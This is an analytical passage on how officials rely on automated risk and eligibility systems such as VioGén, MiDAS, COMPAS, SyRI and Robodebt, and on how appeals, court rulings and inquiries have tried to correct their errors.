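When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner, a police officer answers a set of questions and the VioGén system calculates her risk level. The level affects her protection, which ranges from occasional discreet checks to much closer police attention. Officers can raise the level if they think she is in greater danger.

Spanish police officers seldom change the risk level that the VioGén system assigns. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) cites a 2014 study in which officers kept the automatic result in 95 per cent of cases. The same figure appears in *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit by the Spanish foundation Eticas. Officials repeated it in *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times investigation carried by the Malaysian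 newspaper The Star. This could mean that officers behaved the same way for a decade, or that people have kept repeating one old measurement. A current figure, broken down by risk level and police station, would be more useful.

According to the AI Incident Database's account of the audit, officers raise the level even less often when they feel overworked, and unclear instructions on when to intervene could lead different officers to treat similar women differently. The auditors caution that the victims and lawyers in their sample were not representative.

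Officers mostly have to accept VioGén's formula without verifying it. The psychologist in charge of the system called it a "simple algorithm" but declined to disclose the exact version to AlgorithmWatch. Eticas offered the authorities a free and confidential internal audit, which they welcomed but never took up, so in 2021 it began an external audit with the Ana Bella Foundation, which supports survivors of domestic violence (Eticas, 2024).

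Most officers have no time to study the formula, so a good audit can reasonably replace a personal understanding of it. Officers could use the audit to see how often each risk level proves too low and adjust their caution. Spain's Interior Ministry has published some figures of this kind, which show that about 8 per cent of women rated at negligible risk and 14 per cent of those rated at low risk reported further harm. An officer who knows that roughly one in seven women rated "low" reported further harm will be less inclined to treat the rating as "safe". But an audit cannot show that a particular woman's husband threatened her again yesterday. If officers treat a favourable audit as a reason to stop asking questions, they will rely more on the system in exactly the cases where they have information it lacks.

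A woman might notice that an officer had misunderstood her answer. But only 35 per cent of the women in Eticas' audit knew their risk score, so most had no reason to question it.

The most serious evidence against VioGén comes from a judicial review of 98 homicides of women whom the system had assessed. The New York Times found that 55 of the women had scores of negligible or low risk. These cases are a strong reason to examine how police handled low scores, but they can't show the system's error rate because the review covered only women who were killed.

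Suppose police had assessed 100,000 women and rated 80,000 of them at negligible or low risk. If 55 of those 80,000 and 43 of the other 20,000 were killed, the rates would be about 7 and 22 per 10,000. Women with higher ratings would have been killed at about three times the rate of the others, but most of the deaths would still have been among women rated at negligible or low risk. To learn whether officers should have raised more scores, investigators would have to compare the files of the women who were killed with those of similar women who were not, and look for warning signs that were available to officers at the time.

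Poland's records are harder still to judge, because the ministry never established which profile was right for whom. It set the formula's cut-offs to put about 60 per cent of people in profile II, later raised that target to 70 per cent, and did not estimate anyone's chance of finding work. It therefore had no standard for judging whether a counsellor who changed a profile had corrected a mistake or made one.

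Flaszyńska reports that in a 2016 ministry survey of 327 job centres, 44.6 per cent said profiling did not help them direct support better. Almost 88 per cent considered the list of help allowed under each profile unsuitable. For many offices, then, the problem was these limits on help, and overriding a profile could only replace one restricted list with another.

Poland abolished the profiles in June 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal had ruled against parts of the scheme. It kept the questionnaire but made it optional, so counsellors no longer have to produce a score. It also added space for answers in the counsellor's own words and left the calculation of the two underlying scales unchanged. The same reform opened every kind of help to everyone, so a rise in the number of people finding work after the change would not show whether counsellors had been relying on the formula too much.

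## How people challenge automated decisions, and how often they succeed

When staff don't correct a wrong output, the affected person usually has to get it corrected, and most people never try. Members of private US Medicare plans appeal only about one refusal in ten. When Michigan's unemployment agency re-examined fraud findings that nobody had appealed, it reversed most of them. Appeal records are therefore a poor guide to how often a system is wrong, and an even worse guide to whether officials learn from the cases they lose.

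### What people need before they can object

Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, interviewed 21 people who had let out their homes to holidaymakers, mostly in the Netherlands and Spain. The interviews were about a machine-learning system that Amsterdam had designed, but not deployed, to help decide which reports of illegal letting to investigate. Participants read a fictional warning letter that accused them of illegal letting, mentioned a possible penalty of €21,750 and gave them six weeks to object by phone. They then saw an information sheet based on the city's public register.

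All 21 participants first wanted to know why the system had flagged them. The sheet listed feature weights, such as "street code +3.87" and "anonymous reporter +2.5", which gave them nothing to rebut. "Don't give me these numbers," said one participant, who wanted to know which rule the city thought had been broken. Someone with a licence could have answered that accusation by sending in a copy. People who had never let their homes would have had to prove that they hadn't, and some participants wanted to question the system itself only when they imagined being in that situation.

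Participants who had worked on AI fairness wanted to examine the model and how the city had developed it, while those who knew little about AI did not see how technical information would help their case. Many wanted an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge to support them. They also thought it more realistic to challenge the system as a group.

The participants were reacting to an imagined accusation, and they were probably better equipped to fight one than most people, since 13 of the 21 had a background in computer science, engineering or law. Someone without that background who has just lost help with their rent is likely to need more support than they did.

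Social counsellors already give some claimants this kind of support. In *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026) worked with counsellors to design an interface for understanding and contesting a welfare fraud detection system. They studied what information counsellors needed, then built and evaluated rough and detailed prototypes. Counsellors prioritised information about the procedure and tools for exploring the model's predictions. They wanted explanations to be short and to take account of how the information might affect a distressed client. The explanations helped identify possible grounds for a challenge, but the study did not measure whether clients won more cases.

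### Refused visas in Canada

People who aren't given usable reasons for a decision may try to guess what the authority wants and apply again. In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) found this among applicants for Canadian temporary resident visas, which cover visits and transit. The immigration department groups applications by complexity using a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through branching questions. The system can find a routine applicant eligible, but only officers can refuse one, and the department's impact assessment states that officers do not see the system's rules or analysis.

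The researchers compared this assessment and an official peer review with 3,227 Reddit posts about Canadian immigration. Software grouped the posts into 42 topics, and the researchers closely read the three about temporary resident visas, which made up about 5 per cent of the posts. In one post, a traveller with C$1,500 for a four-hour stopover in Canada had been refused for insufficient funds, and a friend asked how much would have been enough. Other users typically answered such questions by suggesting stronger documents for the next application, such as proof of property or a letter from an employer.

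This is recourse rather than contestation because applicants seldom disputed the refusal itself. Peer reviewers had praised the decision tree for its transparency, but that transparency helped reviewers inside government, not the applicants. Officers had made the refusals, so applicants needed the officers' reasons, which a clearer account of the tree would not have given them.

The Reddit posts cannot show that the triage system caused any particular refusal or delay, and the people who wrote them may differ from other applicants. The system could still affect people it does not approve, because faster processing of routine cases does little for applicants whose cases need more checks. The department rated the effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", while applicants described waits that affected job offers and a parent's visit for a birth. Applicants have no refusal letter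 to dispute while they wait.

### Perceived fairness and actual correction

Giving individualized reasons makes decisions seem fairer, especially automated ones. *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024), a study from the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods, tested this with 4,250 people in Germany, matched to the population by age, gender and education. Each person read about an asylum seeker's request to move, an application for a daycare place and an application for a master's course. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an automated system had decided and what reasons the decision letter gave. Participants rated fairness on a seven-point scale.

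| Reason given | In the daycare letter | Gain over no reason, human decision | Gain over no reason, automated decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention of rules | The authority followed the applicable regulations | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| General criteria | Places depend on capacity at the chosen centres | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Counterfactual | Centres further away might have had a place | 0.74 | 1.10 |
| Cause in this case | The chosen centres have no free places | 0.82 | 1.22 |

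Participants rated human decisions as fairer than automated ones for every type of letter, but the gap was smaller when the letter gave individual reasons. It was 0.17 points when the letter gave the cause of the decision, 0.21 points when it gave a counterfactual (what would have led to a different decision), and more than 0.47 points for the other letters.

Even the sentence about applicable regulations raised the ratings, although it gave the parent nothing to check. An agency could therefore make its decisions seem fairer without making mistakes easier to find. People who wrongly believe a refusal is fair may be less likely to appeal. The experiment did not test this, because participants judged other people's cases and could not appeal.

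Human involvement can also make people more confident in automated decisions. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) surveyed 223 people about the detection of illegal holiday lets. Respondents viewed a human working with AI more favourably than AI alone, including in its ability to decide well. But they could be just as confident if the official approved every case the AI flagged without reading the file.

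### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

The share of appeals that succeed does not measure how many mistakes are corrected. Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 people, 1,000 of them (10 per cent) wrongly. Fifty of the wrongly refused people appeal, as do 90 of the 9,000 rightly refused. The tribunal reverses 45 decisions, all of them wrong refusals. The success rate is 32 per cent (45 of 140 appeals), but the tribunal has corrected only 4.5 per cent of the wrong refusals, and 955 remain.

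The two rates differ because the reversal rate also depends on who appeals. Let *e* be the share of refusals that are wrong, *a* the share of wrongly refused people who appeal, *b* the share of rightly refused people who appeal, and *c* the share of wrong refusals that the tribunal reverses when it sees them. If it never reverses a right refusal, then

reversal rate = *eac* / (*ea* + (1 − *e*)*b*).

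In the example, *e* is 0.10, *a* is 0.05, *b* is 0.01 and *c* is 0.90. The next table shows what happens when some of these change.

| | Original example | Ten times as many people appeal | Better system, fewer weak appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Appeals by wrongly refused people | 50 | 500 | 50 |
| Appeals by rightly refused people | 90 | 900 | 10 |
| Reversals | 45 | 450 | 45 |
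| Reversal rate | 32% | 32% | 75% |
| Error rate | 10% | 10% | 2% |
| Wrong refusals left | 955 | 550 | 155 |

An agency that sends clearer letters could correct ten times as many mistakes without changing its reversal rate. A system that makes one fifth as many errors could have more than twice the reversal rate if people with weak cases stop appealing.

The 45 reversals imply that at least 45 of the 10,000 refusals were wrong, although this minimum is less certain in practice because tribunals may reverse a decision on evidence the official never had. The same caution applies to the figures from South Africa's grant appeals in the next section. An agency could estimate the error rate by re-examining a random sample of all refusals, including those nobody appealed. With 400 cases and a true error rate of 10 per cent, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points.

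### Michigan's unappealed fraud findings

Michigan re-examined tens of thousands of fraud findings that nobody had appealed. Between October 2013 and August 2015, its unemployment agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to identify people suspected of benefit fraud. Most accounts describe MiDAS as a set of programmed rules, not machine learning.

Michigan's state auditor found in 2016 that only 8 per cent of appealed fraud findings were upheld. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) describes this as a 92 per cent error rate, but the figure covers only findings that people appealed. The auditor also found that the unemployment agency had not properly notified people it accused in 2014, which prevented them from appealing in time.

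After an early review of 22,427 of the system's findings in 2016, the agency concluded that 20,965 (93 per cent) were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). By August 2017 the agency had reviewed 62,784 findings against 49,910 people who had not appealed. The table uses figures from the Small Business Association of Michigan's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*.

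| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | 70% |

The findings against people who did not appeal were therefore usually wrong as well. They were reversed somewhat less often than appealed findings, perhaps because people with stronger cases were more likely to appeal. But the agency conducted the review itself and may have applied different standards from the appeal judges, so the two rates are not strictly comparable. According to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017), the state owed $20.8 million in refunds.

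Cases with an investigator had a lower reversal rate, possibly because people caught many of the computer's mistakes. But the agency did not assign cases to investigators at random, so they may have received cases with stronger evidence of fraud. The table also leaves out anyone whom an investigator cleared, so it can't show how many mistakes investigators prevented. Investigators did take part in roughly 9,900 findings that the agency later reversed. This was not necessarily automation bias, since the figures do not show what evidence the investigators had at the time.

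### Refused care in US Medicare

Medicare, the US health programme mainly for older people, has a much larger record of refusals and appeals. Many members get their cover through private Medicare Advantage plans, which issued 4.1 million refusals in 2024, according to figures cited by Terzo (2026) in *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review*. One in ten refusals was appealed, and four in five of those appeals succeeded.

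That works out at about 410,000 appeals, 328,000 of them successful, and 3.7 million unchallenged refusals. The share of all refusals that were wrong would be about 8 per cent if every unchallenged refusal was right and 80 per cent if unchallenged refusals were wrong as often as appealed ones, and the appeal record gives no way to narrow that range.

More detailed figures have the same problem. A 2026 report by the US health department's inspector general, listed by the health magazine POZ, found that health plans overturned nearly all appealed refusals of admission to skilled nursing facilities. This is a good reason to examine those refusals, but it does not establish that nearly all of them were wrong. InsuranceNewsNet's *AI is coming to Medicare claims* notes that some insurers' overturn rates are nearly twice as high as others'. Insurers with higher rates may make worse decisions or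 receive fewer weak appeals. None of these figures separates refusals that involved AI from those that did not.

AI has a clearer role in a pilot within Original Medicare, the part the federal government runs directly. Since January 2026, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR, has required advance approval for more than a dozen procedures in six states. Private contractors review the requests, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, invited them to use AI. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that a human clinician must review every denial.

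The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for records of the pilot and released about 1,000 pages in September 2026. Terzo reports from these records that two contractors turned down 5,944 requests in three months, but the refusal rate cannot be calculated without the number of requests they received. In the foundation's own account, *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Cohen (2026) describes widespread delays and denials, as well as reports of harm to patients. Hanson examined letters from a later release and points out that they do not establish whether patients lost care they needed.

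In Texas, contractors initially approved about 62 per cent of requests, and the share rose to 84 per cent after physicians reviewed the rest, according to Washington Post figures cited in Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. Physicians therefore approved about 58 per cent of the requests that had not passed at first (22 of every 38). They may often have overridden AI recommendations to refuse. But if the software only approves clear cases and passes the rest to a physician, there were no such recommendations to override, and the physicians were making the first real decision. In either case, the physicians' review was a second stage of the original process, not an appeal.

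A formal appeal is harder to obtain because it becomes available only after a provider has performed the procedure without approval and submitted a claim, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). A patient who needs a spinal injection must therefore find a doctor willing to risk not being paid. Patients also need to know that a contractor has refused their request. In February, CMS told the Arizona contractor that it had sent no decision letters to patients or providers, and in March CMS raised complaints about blank or incomplete letters in Washington state.

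The records described above differ in how far they can connect a refusal to an automated system.

| Decisions | Role of the system | Can the refusals be attributed to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan, computer alone | Programmed rules produced the fraud finding | Yes, but probably not to machine learning |
| Michigan, with an investigator | The system started the case | Only in part |
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | Unknown for individual refusals | No |
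| WISeR | Contractors may use AI, and a clinician reviews each denial | Not individually |
| Canadian visas | The system approves eligibility or passes the case on | No, officers make all refusals |

### Whether successful appeals reach the front line

A win for Mrs Hallam at the tribunal would help other claimants only if someone at the agency traced the mistake to the payroll match, then corrected the match or warned the caseworkers who use it. The ruling may go only to a legal team, while the caseworker moves on to the next flag. Australian tribunals that ruled on individual welfare debts were in a similar position, as a later section explains.

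None of the studies and records described here measures whether officials rely less on a system after people successfully appeal against its outputs. Michigan had changed its process by May 2017 so that employees investigated and decided fraud cases instead of leaving the decision to the computer, the Associated Press (2017) reported. The change followed an audit, a court case and the agency's own mass review, so it would be hard to credit it to individual appeals. Cases sent back by the state's hearing system account for only 0.5 per cent of the reversals in Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Taking the decision away from the computer also does not show whether employees became more sceptical of its flags.

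WISeR contractors can earn up to 20 per cent of the savings from care that Medicare does not pay for, but they lose the payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. If a contractor earns $200 for refusing a $1,000 procedure, and patients overturn one in fifty such refusals, its expected payment per refusal falls only to $196. The appeal penalty will therefore have little effect while successful appeals are rare, although poor quality scores can also reduce a contractor's pay. The penalty also falls on the company, and the clinician who approved the refusal may never hear about it.

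Complaints reached the WISeR contractors faster. Within three months of the launch, CMS had written to four of the six about backlogs, missing letters or questionable patterns of denials. The Arizona contractor replied that its workflows had met the programme's deadlines since 28 February. A regulator can therefore raise problems with a contractor without waiting for appeals. However, these exchanges mostly concerned delays and paperwork, and they do not show whether clinicians began to treat AI outputs differently.

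Even officials who hear about successful appeals may misjudge how often the system is wrong. In the earlier example, a caseworker who made 500 of the refusals would have made about 50 mistakes but seen only about two reversals, and might conclude that the system is almost always right. A manager who circulated the reversal rate would instead give the impression that nearly a third of refusals are wrong, which might lead caseworkers to override too many correct outputs.

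Retraining a model on appeal results could also build in the difference between people who appeal and people who don't. The agency would correct 45 records and leave 955 wrong refusals in the data, labelled as correct. If retired accountants appeal more often than school cooks, the data would include corrections for a larger share of the model's mistakes about accountants. One participant in Yurrita and colleagues' holiday-let interviews wanted the city to stop the system from flagging a person again after a confirmed false alarm. This would protect that person, but the system could still flag everyone else with the same error in their records.

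An agency could test whether feedback helps by sending the reasons for each reversal to a random half of its teams, then planting known errors in both groups' later cases. If the feedback works, the teams that received it should catch more of the planted errors without overturning more correct outputs. The agency could also re-examine randomly chosen refusals and give some teams the results, which would include mistakes that nobody had appealed.

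## Court rulings on outputs that agencies could not explain

The system itself usually stays in place after a claimant wins an individual appeal. To challenge the system, people generally have to go to court, where judges often cannot inspect an output any better than the official could. The judges must then decide whether the missing information should count against the person, who cannot prove that the output is wrong, or the public body, which cannot prove that it is right. Courts have reached different conclusions, partly because laws differ on which side bears the burden of proof.

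### A secret score with warnings

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received an assessment from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rated Loomis high risk on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, his record under supervision and the risk assessment. The sentences totalled 11 years, six of them in prison.

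Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, kept secret how it weighed factors and calculated scores. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure, because he could not check whether his score was accurate. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his argument in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). He had seen the scores and a list of 21 questions and answers about his history, including his 12 arrests, so he could have corrected a false answer.

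The chance to check the data protects a defendant against errors in it, but not against a bad formula. If the list had wrongly shown 12 arrests instead of two, Loomis could have proved the mistake but not how much it had raised his score. If 12 had been correct, he could not have argued that the formula gave arrests too much weight.

Secrecy also weakened Loomis's complaint about gender. He argued that COMPAS treated gender as a cause of crime, while the state said it only compared men with other men. The court did not decide who was right. It accepted that using gender made the scores more accurate, and held that Loomis had not met his burden of proving that the judge relied on gender.

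The court did limit how judges may use the scores. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely under supervision. Judges must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Each report containing a score must also warn them that:

- the developer keeps the weights secret;
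- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies have raised questions about bias against minority offenders;
- nobody has yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population;
- the tool was meant for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack added that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. That distinction is hard to enforce if reliance means letting an output change a decision. Suppose a judge would give probation to 60 of 100 defendants without seeing their scores, but to only 50 after seeing them. In each of the ten changed cases, the judge can truthfully cite the crime and the defendant's record, and an appeal court could not tell from those reasons that the score had changed the decision. In Loomis's case, the trial judge said afterwards that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and the Supreme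 Court accepted this.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but thought the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked but received few answers. The court had also refused, over her dissent, to accept a written submission from Northpointe.

### Whether the warnings changed anything

The law professor Christopher Slobogin doubted at the time that judges could follow the instructions. He told ProPublica that, all else being equal, a high score would make a minimum sentence much less likely.

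In *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*, the best available test of Wisconsin's warnings, Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) asked 878 members of the American public with jury experience to decide on bail in fifty past cases whose outcomes were known. The warnings changed participants' estimates of the risk of reoffending and their confidence in those estimates, but not their bail decisions. Participants also became no better at identifying the defendants who reoffended within two years. Plainer language and information about the low accuracy of the predictions made essentially no difference.

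One version, which combined strong graphical warnings with feedback and payment for correct answers, did make participants follow the advice less often. But they mainly rejected it when it was closer to the truth. A general warning gives people a reason to doubt every score without showing them which ones are bad.

Judges might respond differently because they have more experience and must give written reasons, and because sentencing involves more than predicting reoffending. Wisconsin's records could provide a better test. COMPAS labels scores of 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high", so researchers could compare the sentences of defendants who scored 7 with those of similar defendants who scored 8, before and after July 2016. If the warnings reduced reliance on the labels, the difference between the two groups' sentences should have shrunk.

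### When secrecy counted against the agency

In Houston, a school district used secret scores to help decide which teachers to dismiss. The software company SAS calculated them with a statistical model that compared pupils' test results with expected progress. Teachers could not recalculate their scores, and the district did not check them. The district also would not promptly correct a known mistake, because changing one teacher's data meant paying to rerun the whole analysis, which could alter every other teacher's score.

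In 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers' due process claim to go to trial, reasoning that they had no meaningful way to verify their scores. The judge rejected their other constitutional claims and did not order SAS to reveal its method, since the district could protect the company's secrets by not using the scores to dismiss people. The district settled later that year, agreeing not to dismiss teachers based on such scores while they had no way to verify them. No court made a final ruling that the district had violated due process.

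In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, Idaho had to disclose the formula it used to set care budgets for around 4,000 adults with developmental disabilities. Many budgets had fallen sharply in 2011, and the state at first withheld the formula as a trade secret. Disclosure during the lawsuit showed that the formula was a spreadsheet based on past records, and that the state had discarded about two thirds of those records as incomplete or unreliable before building it. In 2016 a federal judge held that the budget tool was arbitrary and violated due process. The state agreed in a settlement to develop a new method and to protect people's budgets in the meantime.

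The Loomis court treated the lack of a local validation study as a reason to warn judges. The Idaho judge had the formula and evidence of how the state built it, and so could find the tool unsound. A defendant who cannot obtain such evidence may lose a challenge to an equally poor tool.

European courts have been less willing to let secrecy disadvantage the affected person. The Dutch government's System Risk Indication (SyRI) combined data from many public bodies to flag people for possible benefit, tax or labour fraud. The government withheld the risk model and its indicators, partly because people might change their behaviour to avoid detection. It told the court that the system did not use self-learning methods, but the judges could not verify this.

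In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The state had to justify interfering with that right, and it had not done so because nobody outside government could check how SyRI worked or whether it discriminated. The court did not find that SyRI's flags were usually wrong. The government stopped using SyRI and did not appeal.

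Police in South Wales used live facial recognition software to compare passers-by with people on watchlists. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, challenged its use on two occasions, once when he was shopping and once when he was at a protest. The manufacturer would not disclose its training data, so the police could not establish whether the data were balanced between demographic groups.

The Court of Appeal ruled in Bridges's favour in August 2020. The rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on watchlists and where to use the cameras, which breached Article 8. The force had also breached its legal duty to consider equality, because it had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The police pointed out that an officer checked every match before anyone acted on it. The judges replied that people also misidentify others, and that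 a human check did not fulfil the force's duty to investigate the software.

The force paused live deployments, rewrote its policies and later resumed. Tests by the National Physical Laboratory, published in 2023, found no statistically significant differences between demographic groups at the settings the police intended to use. The ruling therefore led to better evidence about the software, which supported its continued use, although officers cannot use that evidence to determine whether a particular match is correct.

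Spain's Supreme Court went furthest on disclosure. In September 2025 it ordered the government to give Civio, a group that campaigns for open government, access to the source code of BOSCO under the right to public information. BOSCO is a rule-based program that tells electricity companies whether a customer qualifies for a discount on their bills. Civio had asked for the code after finding signs that the program rejected some eligible people, including certain pensioners. The government had refused, citing intellectual property and security, and two lower courts had agreed.

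Source code is especially useful for a system like BOSCO, because an outsider can compare each programmed rule with the law. The code for a machine-learning model might show how the developers trained it but not why it refuses particular people. Even with BOSCO, a customer would also need to know what data the program had received.

### South Africa's automated grant checks

The Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 (about US$23) a month to South African adults with very little income. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) verifies applicants' means with database matches and a fixed limit, neither of which requires machine learning. It searches for applicants in government records, including those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid. It also checks how much money entered the applicant's bank account that month, and refuses the grant if the total exceeds R624. If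 the two checks conflict, the bank check prevails.

The check of applicants' bank accounts can record a deposit correctly but wrongly count it as income. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), an explainer by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, gives the examples of a temporary loan and money received on someone else's behalf. An applicant who received R700 to pass on to a relative would appear to have R700 of income.

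In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), two organisations challenged the rules in the Gauteng High Court. Unlike Loomis, they did not have to uncover a hidden formula, because the faults were already well known. Both sides accepted that the government databases were unreliable, and SASSA had called the bank check a blunt instrument in its own reports. The organisations also cited a 2021 estimate that the system falsely rejected 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, or 35 per cent. That estimate partly reflected unemployment data that were one to two years old, and predates the rules the court examined.

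Applicants could appeal to an independent tribunal within 90 days, but only online and only on the evidence they had supplied when they applied. The application form did not let them upload additional information, so someone with a letter proving that the R700 was a loan could not submit it at either stage. The government conceded in court that this appeal process was too narrow.

Roberts (2026) reports in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* that the organisations later called a 99 per cent rejection rate on appeal a sign of systemic failure. Like the reversal rates discussed earlier, this figure does not show how many refusals were wrong, but the ban on new evidence makes it more likely that the tribunal left mistakes uncorrected. A version of Roberts's article on the news site allAfrica adds that the appeals repeated the same verification methods.

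In January 2025, Judge Leonard Twala ruled that the database and bank checks, the online-only applications and the ban on new evidence were unconstitutional. They violated the rights to equality and social security because they excluded eligible people, and because SASSA treated applicants for this grant differently from other grant applicants without good reason. The judge also found that the government was using the barriers to save money.

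Approvals fell from 10.9 million in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April, which the judgment attributes to stricter rules. But applications fell in the same proportion, from 15.8 million to 8.1 million, so about 69 per cent succeeded in both months. The new rules had also lowered the income limit and ended offline applications. Much of the fall may therefore reflect people who did not apply, and who would not appear in rejection or appeal rates.

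The Gauteng High Court allowed the government to appeal against the whole judgment in March 2025. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, the government's lawyers argued that replacing automated processing with human intervention would cause "administrative paralysis", according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*. If an official spent ten minutes a month on each of the roughly 15 million people in the system, SASSA would need more than 15,000 full-time staff for these checks.

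This is a good argument against reviewing everyone by hand, but a weaker one against reviewing disputed refusals. The two organisations had proposed a narrower alternative for the bank check, under which SASSA would report on how it was fixing the faults and disregard the results until the court was satisfied. Allowing new evidence on appeal would also help, but only for people who managed to appeal, and they might have no money for food while they waited.

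The Supreme Court of Appeal has not yet ruled. Damons (2026) reported on 25 November, in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*, that the government was delaying its planned replacement for the grant until the judgment. GroundUp reports that SASSA has added self-help kiosks at its offices but still checks bank accounts every month. These checks still determine who receives the grant, almost two years after the High Court ruled against them.

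### What each legal ground can achieve

| Ground | Cases | What the court examines | What a successful claim can bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Due process | Loomis, Houston, Idaho | Whether people can check and answer an output that affects them | Disclosure, a fairer procedure or an end to that use |
| Privacy | SyRI, Bridges | Whether the law justifies and limits the use of personal data | Clearer limits or an end to the system |
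| Equality | Bridges, South Africa | Whether the authority has investigated or justified unequal treatment | Tests for bias or another way to apply |
| Access to information | BOSCO | Whether there is a good reason for secrecy | Disclosure, even to someone the system never assessed |

Due process claims are the most relevant to appropriate reliance, because they concern whether someone can find and correct a wrong output. But the person bringing the claim usually needs a recognised interest at stake, such as a job or a benefit. A privacy claim can stop a system before anyone proves it makes mistakes, but it can also stop an accurate one. Access to information can help outsiders find errors that affect thousands of people, but it does not stop the agency from using the system while they look.

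None of these remedies gave front-line officials a reason for each output. Wisconsin's judges received only general warnings about the tool. The European rulings on SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet Austria, discussed earlier, require that the affected person receive an explanation of their case, but the official may never see it.

### Why decided cases are a poor sample

The public body lost at some stage in six of these seven cases, but that does not mean people usually win. Bringing a challenge requires someone to know about the system, have a lawyer and be able to spend several years on the case. A teachers' union, civil liberties groups and a think tank could do this, but few people who were refused a small grant could do it alone. Victories are also easier to find than claims that failed early or settled privately.

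Settlements also make court rulings less representative of all disputes. In 1984 the legal scholars George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued that parties tend to settle when the likely result is clear, which leaves courts with the closer disputes. An agency may withdraw an obviously indefensible system before a judgment, and a claimant with a hopeless case may never sue. Court rulings therefore cannot show how often agencies use outputs they do not understand.

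These rulings are weak evidence of how court decisions affect reliance elsewhere. Houston's school board had let its contract with SAS lapse in 2016, the year before the judgment, so the ruling was not why it stopped buying the scores. British police forces expanded live facial recognition after Bridges won his case. In the Netherlands, the student finance agency kept using a risk profile to select students for fraud checks until 2023, more than three years after the SyRI judgment. It stopped after journalists reported that the checks fell disproportionately on students with a migration background.

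## Official inquiries into automated benefit and care decisions

Official inquiries often have to find out which officials knew about a system's faults, whereas a court deciding whether the system was lawful seldom does. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), which investigated Australia's best-known failure of automated welfare, obtained more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Like court rulings, inquiries are a poor guide to how common such failures are, because governments rarely order them unless something has gone badly wrong.

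### Robodebt's averaged incomes

Robodebt, a scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits, relied on a simple calculation, not AI. Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office supplied earnings for the whole year. If people could not use old payslips to explain a mismatch, the system divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight.

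Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then claims a benefit for the other half and correctly reports earning nothing. The annual total of A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150, the calculation produces an overpayment of A$175 a fortnight, or A$2,275 over 13 fortnights, even though the student owes nothing.

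Government lawyers advised in 2014 that the law did not allow debts based on this kind of averaging, but the scheme went ahead without a change in the law. It recovered more than A$750 million from almost 400,000 people between 2016 and 2019, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public*.

The agency went on averaging other people's incomes after losing appeals. From 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled in individual cases that an average could not by itself prove a debt. These first-level rulings were unpublished and bound the agency only in the case at hand. The agency did not appeal to the tribunal's higher level, where a defeat would have been public. Occasional defeats like these give an agency little financial reason to change, and the same is true of the penalty for Medicare contractors who lose an appeal.

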